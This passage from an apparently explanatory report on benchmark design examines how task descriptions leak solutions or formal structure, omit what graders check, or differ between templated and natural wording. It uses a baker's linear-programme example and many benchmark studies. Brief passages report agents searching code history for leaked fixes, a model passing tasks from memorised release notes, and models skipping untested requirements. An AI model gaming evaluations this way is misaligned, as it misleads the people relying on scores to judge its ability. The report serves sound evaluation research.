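Other deletions may have removed too little. In the Django example, the edited description omits the two lines of replacement code but still identifies the faulty line. After the deletions, the agent still solved 11 of the 16 issues (69%) that had contained only a direct solution, compared with 25 of the 45 (56%) that had contained only hints. If anything, it depended less on the direct solutions, although Aleithan concludes that they helped it more than hints did.

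A better experiment would select tasks without regard to earlier success and run each original and edited description several times. It could also test the suspect text alone. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), in which agents diagnose bugs in distributed systems, compares a report that includes its issue ID, the same report without the ID, and only the ID and the project's name. Models given only the ID and name, without access to the code, scored zero.

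An ID can still reveal the answer if the agent can look it up. In early runs of the same benchmark, the folder names included the ID and the code's history included later changes, and agents searched for the fix. After the builders removed the later changes, GPT-5.4's attempts with signs of leakage fell from 102 to 4 out of 360. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that when a similar leak was blocked, 186 of one model's successes became failures and 15 failures became successes. Those 15 give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance, and 186 is far more than chance would explain.

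## Descriptions that give away the formal structure

Suppose a description states the baker's problem as a linear programme, with formulas for the profit and both limits. The system then only has to copy the formulas into a program, because a standard solver can find the solution in a fraction of a second. The writer of the description has already done the hard part, which is working out from a baker's remarks which quantities to choose and what limits them. Searching the description for the reference solution would find nothing, because the text doesn't mention 30 loaves or 20 cakes.

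Other fields divide the work in the same way. A planning program can search for a sequence of actions once someone has stated the goal formally, and a database can answer a question once someone has written the query. Benchmarks in these fields often test the translation from words into a formal goal or query. A description that closely follows the formal version removes much of what these benchmarks are meant to measure.

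### Five channels

Suppose the baker's figures are in two tables, `recipes` and `stock`, and the system can call a function named `solve_lp`. A leaky description might run:

> Read `flour_kg`, `oven_min` and `unit_profit` for loaves and cakes from `recipes`, then read `on_hand` from `stock`. Next, formulate a linear programme and pass it to `solve_lp`. The decision variables are the numbers of loaves and cakes. The objective is to maximise total profit. Total flour use must not exceed the flour on hand. Total oven time must not exceed 700 minutes. Both variables must be non-negative.

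A baker with the same files might write:

> what should I bake tomorrow to make the most money? just loaves and cakes. the recipes and stock sheet are in the folder, they've got what I earn on each. oven's mine from 8 in the morning till 7.40 at night and only fits one thing at a time. everything sells

Both versions lead to 30 loaves and 20 cakes, since the baker has the oven for 700 minutes. The leaky version reveals the structure in five ways.

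| Channel | Leaky version | Natural version | Work that the leak removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Names `flour_kg` and `solve_lp` | Mentions a stock sheet | Finding the right column and tool |
| Step order | "Read", "then", "next" | States only the goal | Planning the steps |
| One sentence per constraint | Separate sentences for flour, oven time and non-negative amounts | Describes the oven and the day | Working out what limits the plan |
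| Technical vocabulary | "Linear programme", "decision variables" | "Make the most money" | Recognising the type of problem |
| Only relevant data | The tables hold only the figures needed | The folder also holds last year's profits and next week's flour delivery | Choosing the right figures |

A reviewer who reads only the description will miss the last channel, because it depends on the files that come with the text.

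Like the fixes that users suggest in bug reports, these details are not always faults. An analyst who uses a database every day may well name its columns in a request.

### Explicit and abstract planning problems

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) deliberately varies how closely the text follows the formal object. In this benchmark, a model has to translate a description into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard language for planning programs. The model receives a file that defines the possible actions and has to write a second file that lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start and the facts that must be true at the end.

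Hand-written templates produced the benchmark's 145,918 pairs of descriptions and PDDL problems. The problems come from three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. An explicit description has a sentence for each formal fact. In one example with three blocks, "b2 is on b3" corresponds to `(on b2 b3)`, so a model can translate the text line by line. The abstract description of a similar problem describes two towers, of heights 1 and 2, and the goal of turning each upside down. The model has to work out which facts describe those towers, and that the block at the bottom of the taller one must end up on top.

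The start and the goal can each be described explicitly or abstractly, so one formal problem can have up to four wordings. These differ mainly in how much of the problem's structure they reveal.

The comparison needs a grader that accepts every correct translation. Suppose the goal is for b3 to be on b2, with nothing on b1 or b3. It follows that b1 and b2 are on the table, so a file that adds those two facts describes the same goal as a file that omits them. Zuo and colleagues therefore check equivalence in three steps:

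1. Turn the start and the goal of each file into graphs, with a node for every object and every fact, and links from each fact to the objects it concerns.
2. Add to each goal all the facts that must be true in every goal state the robot can reach.
3. Join the start and goal graphs of each file, then test whether the objects in one file can be paired with those in the other so that all the facts agree.

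If the text asks only for "a tower of height 3", the model can use any blocks. The check then compares the starts and the goals separately, so the choice of blocks doesn't matter. A grader that compared the files as text would penalise abstract descriptions because they allow more correct answers.

A program could read 96.1% of the files GPT-4o wrote for the test problems and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% matched the problem in the text. Google's Gemma 2 27B had the highest match rate, 34.2%, after training on the benchmark's own examples. Zuo and colleagues say that abstract descriptions were particularly challenging, but their charts divide the results only by model and toy world, so the size of the effect is unclear. Many errors also had little to do with the wording. Models often added object types that the supplied action file did not use, and accuracy rose considerably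 when the check ignored this mistake.

Abstract descriptions can be unnatural too. One template produces "1 balls are distributed across the same number of grippers", which no user would type.

A later study, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to provide the missing comparison. The researchers gave 20 models 13,203 of the benchmark's descriptions. The best model, Meta's largest Llama 3.1, wrote an equivalent problem for about 32% of them. The researchers then selected 160 problems, 40 for each combination of explicit or abstract start and goal, and asked the models for plans. The models did better when the start was abstract, but their results showed no pattern based on whether the goal was abstract.

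That result is not evidence about the effect of wording, because the models in this experiment received the PDDL problems instead of the labeled descriptions. Any difference must come from the problems themselves or from chance. Chance is a real possibility because the best model produced valid plans for only 27 of the 160 problems.

### Vague requests to agents with tools

In descriptions of tool-use tasks, the order of the steps often gives away the most. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier benchmarks for instructions that include detailed plans and so leave the agent little to plan. One of their examples is MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks in five applications. Most instructions in their own benchmark, Toolathlon, are short and vague. It has 108 tasks in 32 applications, including email, spreadsheets and online shops.

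In one task, the agent has to update a company's records of job candidates from a set of résumés, and treat applicants for closed positions differently. The request doesn't specify the format of the records or where open positions are listed. The agent can copy the format from existing entries and look up the positions in the same workspace. Because the builders put these facts in the environment instead of the description, the text reveals less but the task still has a definite answer.

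This takes a lot of work, partly because the surrounding files and accounts have to contain everything the text omits. Each task took four to six hours to implement, and each round of checks took about five more.

Some instructions are less vague. In another published example, a teacher asks the agent to look for homework in the email, download the Python files, run each one in the terminal and enter a mark of 10 or 0 in the course system. The request gives nearly the whole sequence of steps and names two files to consult. In the main evaluation, the agent also receives only the applications useful for the task. This tells it where to work, although it still has to choose from an average of about 70 tools.

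The best model in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. The older Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 26.8 turns of tool calls on Toolathlon and 18.5 on MCPMark. But Toolathlon's tasks also involve more applications, so the extra turns may not be due to vagueness. A direct test would give agents a vague and a step-by-step version of each task. MCP-Bench already has the material for this test, since its builders kept the detailed task from which they wrote each conversational request.

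### Optimisation without formulas or ready-made data

*FrontierOR* (2026) has explicit rules for keeping formal structure out of its text. Its 180 tasks come from published papers in operations research, the field that studies problems like the baker's on an industrial scale. The tested model reads a description and the formats for input and output, then writes a program to solve the problem. The descriptions follow four style rules:

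- Write continuous prose, with no formulas, numbered lists or headings.
- Put mathematical relationships into words, such as "each machine serves at most one product per period".
- Replace terms such as "decision variable" and "objective function" with everyday phrases about what a company must decide or wants to achieve.
- Leave out common-sense facts, such as that amounts can't be negative, unless a reader could not infer them from the situation.

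These rules remove the technical vocabulary, but the text still has to cover the whole formal model. Fifteen researchers checked that every element of the model had a complete and unambiguous description. A reader can therefore still turn each statement into a constraint. The builders also based the input format on the mathematical formulation, so its fields probably show which quantities matter.

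*FrontierOR* also reports an experiment that in effect leaks the whole structure. Five strong models received the usual descriptions of 50 tasks, then the same descriptions with the full mathematical formulation added. The main score is the share of large test cases on which a program finds a solution within 1% of the one found by Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, in no more time than Gurobi took.

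The average score barely changed, from 28.6% to 27.5%. Claude Fable 5 gained 9.2 points, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost 7.6. With only 50 tasks, changes of this size in a single model could be due to chance.

The formulas may have added little because the descriptions already revealed so much, or because the difficulty is in designing a program that is fast enough. Both may be true, and the experiment can't separate them. Still, missing or wrong constraints were among the most common errors in the main test, so we might have expected the formulas to help more. Even a description that gives away the whole formal structure raises scores only if the system can do the remaining work.

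A model may also know the structure from its training. When the builders gave Fable 5 only the titles of the source papers, it described specific details of the algorithm for 103 of the 180. This knowledge does not seem to explain its high score, which rose from 39% to 42% when they excluded the tasks from those 103 papers.

Another check tested whether the descriptions favored Claude Opus 4.6, the model that drafted them. The builders had OpenAI's Codex rewrite 20 of them. Opus's main score fell by five points, but three other measures rose slightly. Opus had done well on these 20 tasks before, so some decline was likely even if the wording made no difference.

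*NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) focused on the data. Its word problems came from two existing collections, one of which has an easy and a complex part. A model split each problem into a description without numbers and a set of tables containing them. Some versions also included misleading data that resembled the figures needed, like last year's profits in the baker's folder.

In other versions, the system had to calculate a figure that the original problem supplied. For instance, the baker's £2 profit on a loaf might become a price of £3 and a cost of £1.

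The table shows the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a sample of 15% of the problems.

| Where the numbers are | Textbook problems (NLP4LP) | Mamo, easy | Mamo, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.741 |
| In separate tables | 0.699 | 0.762 | 0.853 |
| In tables with misleading data added | 0.655 | 0.586 | 0.787 |

Opus did better on all three sets when the numbers were in tables instead of the text. Liu and colleagues suggest that tables make complicated problems clearer. That clarity could itself be a structure leak, because if the tables contain only the necessary figures, their headings amount to a list of the formal model's inputs. In early trials, adding irrelevant data had little effect. Scores fell only after the team added misleading data that was closer in meaning to the real inputs, which made the list unreliable.

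The scores should be read with caution. A program receives partial credit for a result close to the right one, so a system that told the baker to make only cakes, for £105 instead of £120, would score 0.875. Programs that don't run score zero, which seems to have distorted some comparisons. GPT-4o scored 0.150 on the textbook problems in both of the simpler settings but 0.627 with misleading data, even though misleading data is very unlikely to make the problems easier. The descriptions are also not natural requests, since each had to begin with "You are" and avoid all numbers, whereas the baker would type "20 kilos".

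### Column names that match the question

In database benchmarks, a question can give away the formal structure when its wording matches the names in the database. If a user asks for the average water temperature and a column is called `WaterTemperature`, the system can find the column by comparing words. Company databases often have more cryptic names, so a benchmark with clear names may be too easy even if its questions are natural.

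*SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) makes the names in a database or the words in a question less natural by abbreviating them heavily, without changing the intended meaning. For instance, `WaterTemperature` becomes `WtTp`. In tests of three systems on BIRD, a standard collection of database questions, accuracy fell by up to 17%.

Changing the question, the database or both tests different things:

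| Question | Column | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| water temperature | `WaterTemperature` | The words match |
| water temperature | `WtTp` | The match is gone, but the question is still natural |
| WtTp | `WaterTemperature` | The match is gone, and the question is unnatural |
| WtTp | `WtTp` | The words match again, but the question is unnatural |

The second row is the best test of whether a system depends on matching names, because the user's words stay the same. In the third row, a lower score could mean that the system didn't understand the question. Some BIRD questions come with notes that explain columns and calculations. These notes can reveal the same connection, so a builder who removes it from the question has to check the notes too.

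Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, removed the match altogether by studying a database agent that sees business terms, such as "album ID", but not the actual names of tables and columns. One of its tools translates a request in business terms into a database query, and the agent can learn the real names from that query. They asked whether the agent needed the tool for the translation or only for the names.

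Researchers replaced every table and column name in 30 databases with a code such as `t_8e107` or `c_06e4c` and left the data unchanged. Without the translation tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 76.8% of tasks with the original names but only 22.2% with the codes. It had evidently guessed most of the original names from the business terms, or perhaps remembered them, since the databases are public.

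Khoeurn and colleagues then replaced the translation tool with a simple lookup that gives the real name for each business term. Agents with the lookup did better than agents with the translation tool in all eight settings, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The agents had mainly lacked the names, not help with writing the query.

In the first version of the renamed databases, 213 of the 2,312 written descriptions of the data still mentioned the old column names, so the team replaced those references in a second version. Builders who remove identifiers from a task description should also search the accompanying documents.

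### Two measures of structure leakage

The simplest measure is the share of the specification's identifiers that appear in the description. Khoeurn and colleagues used a similar measure to compare what their agents could see. They recorded which column names appeared as whole words in the material an agent had read before answering, and calculated what share of the correct query's columns were among them.

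The baker's specification has seven identifiers: `recipes`, `stock`, `flour_kg`, `oven_min`, `unit_profit`, `on_hand` and `solve_lp`. The leaky version contains all seven, or 100%. The natural version contains only "recipes" and "stock", which are ordinary words that any baker would use, so its share is 2/7, or 29%. If the count includes only the five names that nobody would use in conversation, the shares are 100% for the leaky version and 0% for the natural one.

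Some identifiers are ordinary words that people would use anyway. To account for these, a builder can ask a few people who have never seen the specification to write the same request. If their texts contain 25% of the identifiers and the benchmark's contain 30%, most of the benchmark's overlap is probably ordinary wording. A description with a low share can still give away the formal structure, because the count misses step order, technical vocabulary, the choice of data, and paraphrases such as "the column with the kilos of flour".

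The second measure is the difference in pass rate between paired variants, which shows whether the leak affects the result. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks in a leaky and a natural wording:

| | Passes natural version | Fails natural version |
|---|---|---|
| Passes leaky version | 52 | 18 |
| Fails leaky version | 6 | 24 |

The model passes 70 of the 100 tasks in their leaky versions and 58 in their natural ones, a difference of 12 points. It passes only the leaky version of 18 tasks and only the natural version of 6, and these 24 tasks account for the whole difference. The standard error is √(18 + 6 − (18 − 6)²/100) / 100, or about 4.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 21 points. The leaky wording probably helps, but the effect could be small or very large.

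If the analyst ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of tasks as unrelated, the interval would run from about −1 to 25 points and no longer exclude zero. The result for each task is therefore worth publishing along with the two averages.

The formula assumes one attempt at each version. If each task has several attempts or test cases, the analyst can draw tasks at random, with replacement, many thousands of times and recalculate the difference each time, keeping all the results for a task together. *FrontierOR* used this method to compare programs before and after automatic improvement. The best improvement method raised the main score by 26.5 points on 50 tasks, with an interval of 14.0 to 39.5. With so few tasks, an effect of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from zero, so a study of wording will usually need more tasks.

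### When a lower score means lost information

A lower pass rate on the natural version doesn't prove that the leaky version was too easy. Like Aleithan's deletion of hints from bug reports, a rewrite can remove needed facts along with the leak. In the leaky version of the baker's problem, the sentence about total oven time implies that the oven holds one item at a time. If the rewrite omits this fact, a capable system may make a different assumption and fail.

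The opaque column names are an extreme example. Gemini's success rate fell by 54.6 points, but with coded names and no lookup, the agent had no good way to tell which column held which data, and a person would have failed too. The drop therefore doesn't mean that more than half of Gemini's original successes were undeserved.

The same doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' descriptions without numbers. In one of their automatic checks, a model judges whether the tables contain every value needed to solve the problem. This check would not detect a constraint dropped from the new text. Other model-based reviews were supposed to catch such omissions, but the team acknowledges that some errors may remain.

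A third variant can help separate the two explanations. The builder takes the natural version and restores the missing facts in everyday language, without the identifiers, the steps or the technical terms. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the system passes 70 in the leaky version, 58 in the natural version and 67 in the third. The missing facts then account for nine of the 12 points between the leaky and natural versions. The other three may come from the leak or from the informal style, and confirming so small a difference would take far more than 100 tasks.

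Wrong answers can also provide a clue about whether a system found the structure itself. If the baker's request doesn't mention that the oven fits only one thing, a system might assume that it holds two. The best plan would then be 6 loaves and 67 cakes, for £213. A system that gives this answer has found the structure without help and solved the problem correctly for the oven it assumed.

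## Descriptions that leave out what the grader needs

If the baker forgets to mention how long the oven is free, the message still gives the flour, the baking times and the profits, but the best plan under the flour limit alone is 80 cakes, for a profit of £240. A system that recommends 80 cakes correctly solves the problem as written, but it is marked wrong because the grader's reference answer is 30 loaves and 20 cakes. Omissions like this can lower scores, as happened in RealSWE when bug reports no longer described the desired behaviour.

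### Missing facts that a system can recover

Many omissions from a task description are harmless, and one is a problem only when a competent solver could neither work out the missing fact nor look it up.

| Omitted fact | Where the system could find it | Fair to grade? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can bake a negative number of cakes | Common knowledge | Yes |
| The baker has 20 kg of flour | The stock sheet, if the system can open it | Yes |
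| The baker has the oven for 700 minutes | Only the hidden specification | No, unless the system can ask |
| The answer must list loaves before cakes | Only the grader | No |

Software benchmarks contain many omissions like the last two. One SWE-bench task consists of a user's report that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores its `copy` setting. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, a solution passes only if it warns users, in the exact words the developers chose in a later discussion, that the setting will be removed, but the report doesn't mention a warning. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a task whose requirements are all in a private Slack channel that the agent can't read.

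Other cases are harder to judge, because readers differ in what they can infer. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the tested models as readers. Their system writes extra tests for programs that have already passed a benchmark's own tests. When an extra test checks something that the description implies but doesn't state, they blame the description if more than half of the models usually fail the test. Otherwise, they treat the requirement as inferable and hold the failing models to it.

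In one example from Yao and colleagues, users can add a file name after a colon, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The description leaves out what should happen when the file name itself contains a colon. The reference solution handles this case, but many models' programs don't, so they count the omission as a fault in the description.

The rule is practical but can excuse too much. Yao and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a requirement and skip it because benchmarks rarely reward untested work. Models may also misread a description in the same way, a risk that *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) calls semantic collapse. *TestJack* assumes that the benchmark's own tests never check more than the description requires, so it would not detect the baker's missing oven limit.

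### The dispute over complete descriptions

Some benchmark builders want the description to cover everything the grader checks, so that a failure means the system lacked the ability. Others think this removes the need for judgement, which real work requires.

Bercovich (2026) wrote *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* from experience as a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line. Bercovich argues that instructions should be "sufficiently specified so that meeting them implies passing the tests". They should also be short, ideally two paragraphs, and describe the desired result without explaining how to reach it. In Bercovich's view, every extra sentence is another chance to add an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests miss.

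Task authors know the answer, so they have trouble seeing what their descriptions leave out. In an example from Bercovich, the reference solution to an invoice task corrects misspellings using a particular measure of similarity between words. This works because the author also chose the misspellings, and the solution would have failed on others that were equally plausible. Bercovich looks for reference solutions that investigate the system before fixing it, because one that goes straight to the answer may depend on something only the author knows.

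One argument against complete task descriptions is that developers meet some requirements without being told. In one informal trial, GPT-5 mini wrote a small version of Git, the program that developers use to record changes to their code. It passed some simple tests but let users record and modify files outside the project's folder, a serious fault that the instructions hadn't ruled out. GPT-5.2-Codex, a stronger model, did better overall but made the same mistake in 75% of a small number of runs. By Bercovich's standard, a test for this fault would be unfair unless the instructions covered it, but then the agent would no longer have to think of the danger itself. If builders spell out every such detail, the benchmark mostly tests coding and following instructions, and its scores will overstate how well an agent can replace a developer.

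Supporters of complete descriptions can reply that "obvious to a developer" is a claim about people, and nobody in this trial gave people the task. If nine out of ten developers blocked access to outside files without being told, it would be fair to expect the same of an agent, but if only three did, the test would be checking whether the agent shared the author's preference. Bercovich also expects an agent to understand what an experienced engineer would, so the two sides disagree about how much an author can leave to that understanding without checking it.

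Hidden requirements can also make scores uninformative. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four agent programs on 48 computer tasks, each written in one complete and six incomplete versions. When the instructions left out the rules on what the agent may do, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with complete instructions. But every finished run broke one of the missing rules, so the success rate fell from 76.5% to zero. If all 20 combinations score zero, the result can't show which has better judgement.

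When a description leaves out a fact needed to pass the tests, a model that remembers the fact has an advantage. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A better programmer who had never seen those notes would probably have failed.

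In *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, Wu recommends giving as little context as possible, but enough to make the target unique. The rule is based on a task about simulating photosynthesis in a leaf. Plant scientists use several respectable sets of equations and constants for this, and some defensible choices failed the grader badly. Wu didn't want to supply the constants, because finding them is part of the science, so Wu named the family of models that the reference used and left the agent to find the equations and constants online.

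Under this rule, the baker's oven limit has to be available somewhere, because without it the text describes a different problem, but the description doesn't have to identify the problem as a linear programme. The rule is less helpful for the Git task, where many different programs would be correct and the question is which precautions any of them should include. To answer that, builders need evidence of what competent people do when nobody reminds them.

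### Testing whether a description is sufficient

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, came from the best-known attempt to screen a benchmark for omissions. OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was underspecified and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded any task that received a 2 or 3 from any developer on either question.

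The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the descriptions and 61.1% of the tests. These and other problems ruled out 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that the rule probably removed some good ones. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the 500 tasks chosen for the new version. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

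But the reviewers rated the descriptions without having to solve the tasks from them, and some serious omissions remained. In its 2026 audit of 138 tasks that o3 often failed, OpenAI found that 35.5% had tests that require particular implementation details. Another 18.8% had tests for functionality that the description doesn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct program fails if its author chose another name. In another, the original fix dealt with three bugs, but the description covers only one. The roughly 82 faulty tasks in the audit would make up 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 tasks had no faults.

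The requirements added to SWE-bench Pro's descriptions did not solve the problem. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, automated reviewers and a researcher judged 27.4% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. The faults include omissions, weak tests and misleading descriptions. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

This audit's method is still useful. The automated reviewers could search the project's code and run its tests, which helped them tell which facts were really missing and which an agent could find in nearby code. The engineers formed their opinions before seeing the automated analysis, which reduces the risk of anchoring.

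The checklist by Zhu and colleagues contains several relevant checks:

- State the required answer format and the versions of any tools.
- Verify the reference answer and the task's setup.
- Provide an automatic solver that completes the task.
- Investigate surprising results, such as repeated failures on easy tasks.
- Accept equivalent answers and every end state that a successful agent could reach.

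The solver proves that the hidden specification has a solution, but not that anyone could find it from the description. A solver that reads the baker's linear programme will return 30 loaves and 20 cakes however much the message leaves out. A useful solver would have to start with only what the tested system receives.

*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2022) tested descriptions this way, with people as the solvers. Its collection, LARC, is based on 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In LARC, one person, the describer, studies the examples and writes instructions. Another, the builder, receives only the instructions and the new grid, and has to draw the result.

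After submitting their instructions, describers had to solve the puzzle themselves, and the researchers discarded the instructions of those who failed. This check separated people who misunderstood the puzzle from people who understood it but explained it badly. Describers passed it 75% of the time on average, but builders, working from the instructions, succeeded only about 50% of the time. Even people who have shown they understand a task often fail to explain it well enough for someone else to do it. Of the 400 puzzles, 354 (88%) had at least one description from which another person drew the correct grid.

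A correct grid is hard to produce by luck, so one success is good evidence that the instructions contain enough information. A failure is harder to interpret because the builder may have made a mistake. The test also can't detect leaks, since instructions that gave away the whole answer would pass easily. LARC's descriptions are supposed to explain the method, but anyone who used this test for a benchmark would also need to check for leaks.

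Acquaviva and colleagues also labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions. Phrases that introduce the relevant ideas, or let the builder check the work, were about as common as the steps themselves. Describers often restated a step in other words, which goes against Bercovich's advice to say everything once. A reader who can't ask questions may need some repetition, although agents can often check their understanding against the files they're working on.

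Models can do some of this testing more cheaply. In *BackendForge* (2026), a review agent compares proposed hidden tests with the visible specification and rejects any that check behaviour the specification doesn't clearly require. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, delete facts from existing tasks and run agents several times on each shortened version. They then sort the versions by result:

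| Result | Class | Versions of office tasks (233) |
|---|---|---|
| Every run fails | Outcome-critical | 146 |
| Some runs succeed and results vary | Divergent | 54 |
| Every run succeeds | Benign | 15 |
| Every run reaches the same different result, which fits the shortened text | New task | 18 |

The baker's message without the oven limit belongs in the last class, because every competent system will recommend 80 cakes. Pu and colleagues exclude such versions, since the agent has no reason to think anything is missing. In their example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users.

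### Remedies and what they measure

The simplest remedy is to add the missing fact in everyday words. This keeps the original task as long as the new sentence doesn't bring back the structural cues the builder removed. Other remedies leave the description incomplete but change which ability the benchmark measures.

When a description leaves out a convention, the grader can accept several answers. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*. For example, a request to convert a binary number to decimal doesn't specify whether the input is a number or a piece of text. Their version, MBUPP, has a separate set of tests for each reasonable choice, and a program succeeds if it passes any one set.

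A problem counted as solved if at least one of 25 attempts passed. GPT-4o solved 62.9% of the original problems from the description alone, and 78.5% when the grader accepted alternatives. Clearer descriptions raised this to 88.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from marginally ahead of GPT-4o on the original version to more than four points behind on the new one, so the original was partly testing which model guessed the expected format.

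Thinking of every valid answer is difficult. When a model asked for "camel case" wrote `pythonProgram` instead of `PythonProgram`, Uniyal and colleagues blamed a lack of knowledge. Many programmers would call `pythonProgram` camel case, so the tests seem to have missed another ambiguity. Accepting alternatives also doesn't help when the missing fact is what makes the task difficult. If the grader accepted 80 cakes, a system would only have to compare the profit per kilogram of flour.

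Another option is to put the fact in the environment, as Toolathlon does with its existing records. For example, the baker's oven booking could be in a calendar. The task then also tests whether the system looks for the booking and can find it. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the system may have failed at the search or at the planning. Searching also takes more tokens (the units of text that models process). When Huang and colleagues made the sources and other working details vague or left them out, agents used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with complete instructions, and still succeeded far less often.

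Builders can also let the system ask for missing information. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a user simulator that had access to the deleted facts. On 100 shortened tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% without the tool and 78% with it. It had solved all of the original tasks, partly because the researchers kept only tasks that it and two other models could solve.

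The benchmark now measures whether a system notices missing information and asks a useful question, and a fair score has to account for the user's time. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs on these tasks and gained 32 points, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% and gained 21. Agents also adjust to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user who was waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It also gained less from the executive's answers. A simulated user that always has the answer makes asking look more useful than it would be with a real user, who may not know.

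Asking questions helps only if something in the task suggests that a fact is missing. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit by assigning each run in which the agent asked a question that agent's average result on the complete task. For tasks with no stated goal, the estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. For tasks with missing rules, it rose only from zero to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about rules they had no reason to suspect. The baker's message does contain a clue. It gives baking times, which would be irrelevant if oven time were unlimited, so an attentive system could ask how long the oven is free.

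When nobody is available to answer questions, the grader can give credit for a sensible refusal to guess. This tests whether the system can detect missing information, but a poorly designed grader will also reward doing nothing. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the grader checks only that the records stay the same. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses therefore scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o.

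*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for managing software systems, sorts the cases where an agent takes no action into clarification, refusal, postponement and empty output. For the baker's request, a grader could accept "I need to know how long you have the oven" and reject both silence and a general complaint that the request is unclear. The test should also include complete versions of the same requests, so that a system that always asks about the oven loses marks when the baker has already given the time.

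## Templated and natural descriptions compared

A template can ensure that a description always includes a required detail, such as the oven time in a recipe. But real users don't write in fixed sentences, so a system may behave differently on their requests. Several studies have tried to measure this difference, but in most of them the templated and natural texts also describe different tasks, which makes the effect of the wording hard to isolate.

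### What slot-filling gives the builder

For the baker's problem, a script can write each value into both the template and the linear programme. A solver then finds the best plan, so the builder doesn't have to pay anyone to work out the answers.

The builder can also decide how often each kind of answer appears. If the profit on a cake is between £1 and £4 and the other figures stay the same, the best plan is 30 loaves and 20 cakes. Above £4 it is 35 cakes and no loaves, and below £1 it is 40 loaves and no cakes. To have each kind of answer in a third of the problems, the builder can draw the profit from each range equally often. If the problems later appear in a model's training data, the script can produce a new set with different numbers in seconds.

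Researchers who harvest text can't control how many examples they get of each kind. For his study of political prompts, Chalkidis sorted real chatbot messages by topic, type of request and the user's point of view, which gave 54 combinations. Only seven of them contained more than 50 messages. With templates, he could produce exactly 50 prompts for every combination.

Qi and colleagues defend templates on similar grounds in TREK, their travel-planning benchmark. Their templates contain no cues about order, so a description can't reveal the steps of a plan. The script also calculates each budget. If the cheapest valid plan for a trip costs $5,000, a tight budget falls between $5,100 and $5,500 and a loose one between $6,750 and $9,000. Some trips are impossible because the budget is only 55–92% of the lowest achievable cost. Others are impossible because a hotel, attraction or type of car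 doesn't exist, or because no flight serves the route. Each of these three causes accounts for 89 tasks. The grader then checks every task, and the builders keep only those that turn out as intended.

Labels of this kind can be wrong if the rules behind them are wrong. An earlier version of TREK treated 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible, including elderly travellers and women travelling alone. Qi and colleagues searched their database and found thousands of hotels, attractions and cars that suited both members of each pair. Some of the rules also reflected stereotypes about age or disability. The researchers dropped the list and now exclude only logical contradictions, such as a solo traveller in a party of four, and the combination of fast-paced budget travel with luxury.

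The wording is plainly artificial. One request is for a trip "for disabled traveler, foodie, and photography", three labels from the grader's list. For each label, the grader checks for certain facilities that the request doesn't mention. A hotel suits "photography", for example, if it offers scenic rooms, sunrise calls or photography packages.

GPT-5.6, the best of 15 agents, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the possible trips. It failed to meet these unstated needs on 53.7% of the tasks that had any, while its next most common failure affected 13.3%. So templated descriptions can be hard, though some of the difficulty may come from guessing which facilities the builders had in mind. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up linguistic variety to keep every fact checkable. They suggest having a model paraphrase the finished text, or replacing a label such as "elderly travelers"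 with a remark about a grandmother who struggles with stairs.

### Letting a model write out the template

*DecepEval*, the test of deception by agents, already combines templates with text written by a model. Its builders wrote 110 task outlines by hand, each stating the facts, what the agent can observe and the decision it faces. They turned each outline into a template, filled its slots in ten ways, and had a model write the instructions and supporting files. Another 432 tasks came from real Python code.

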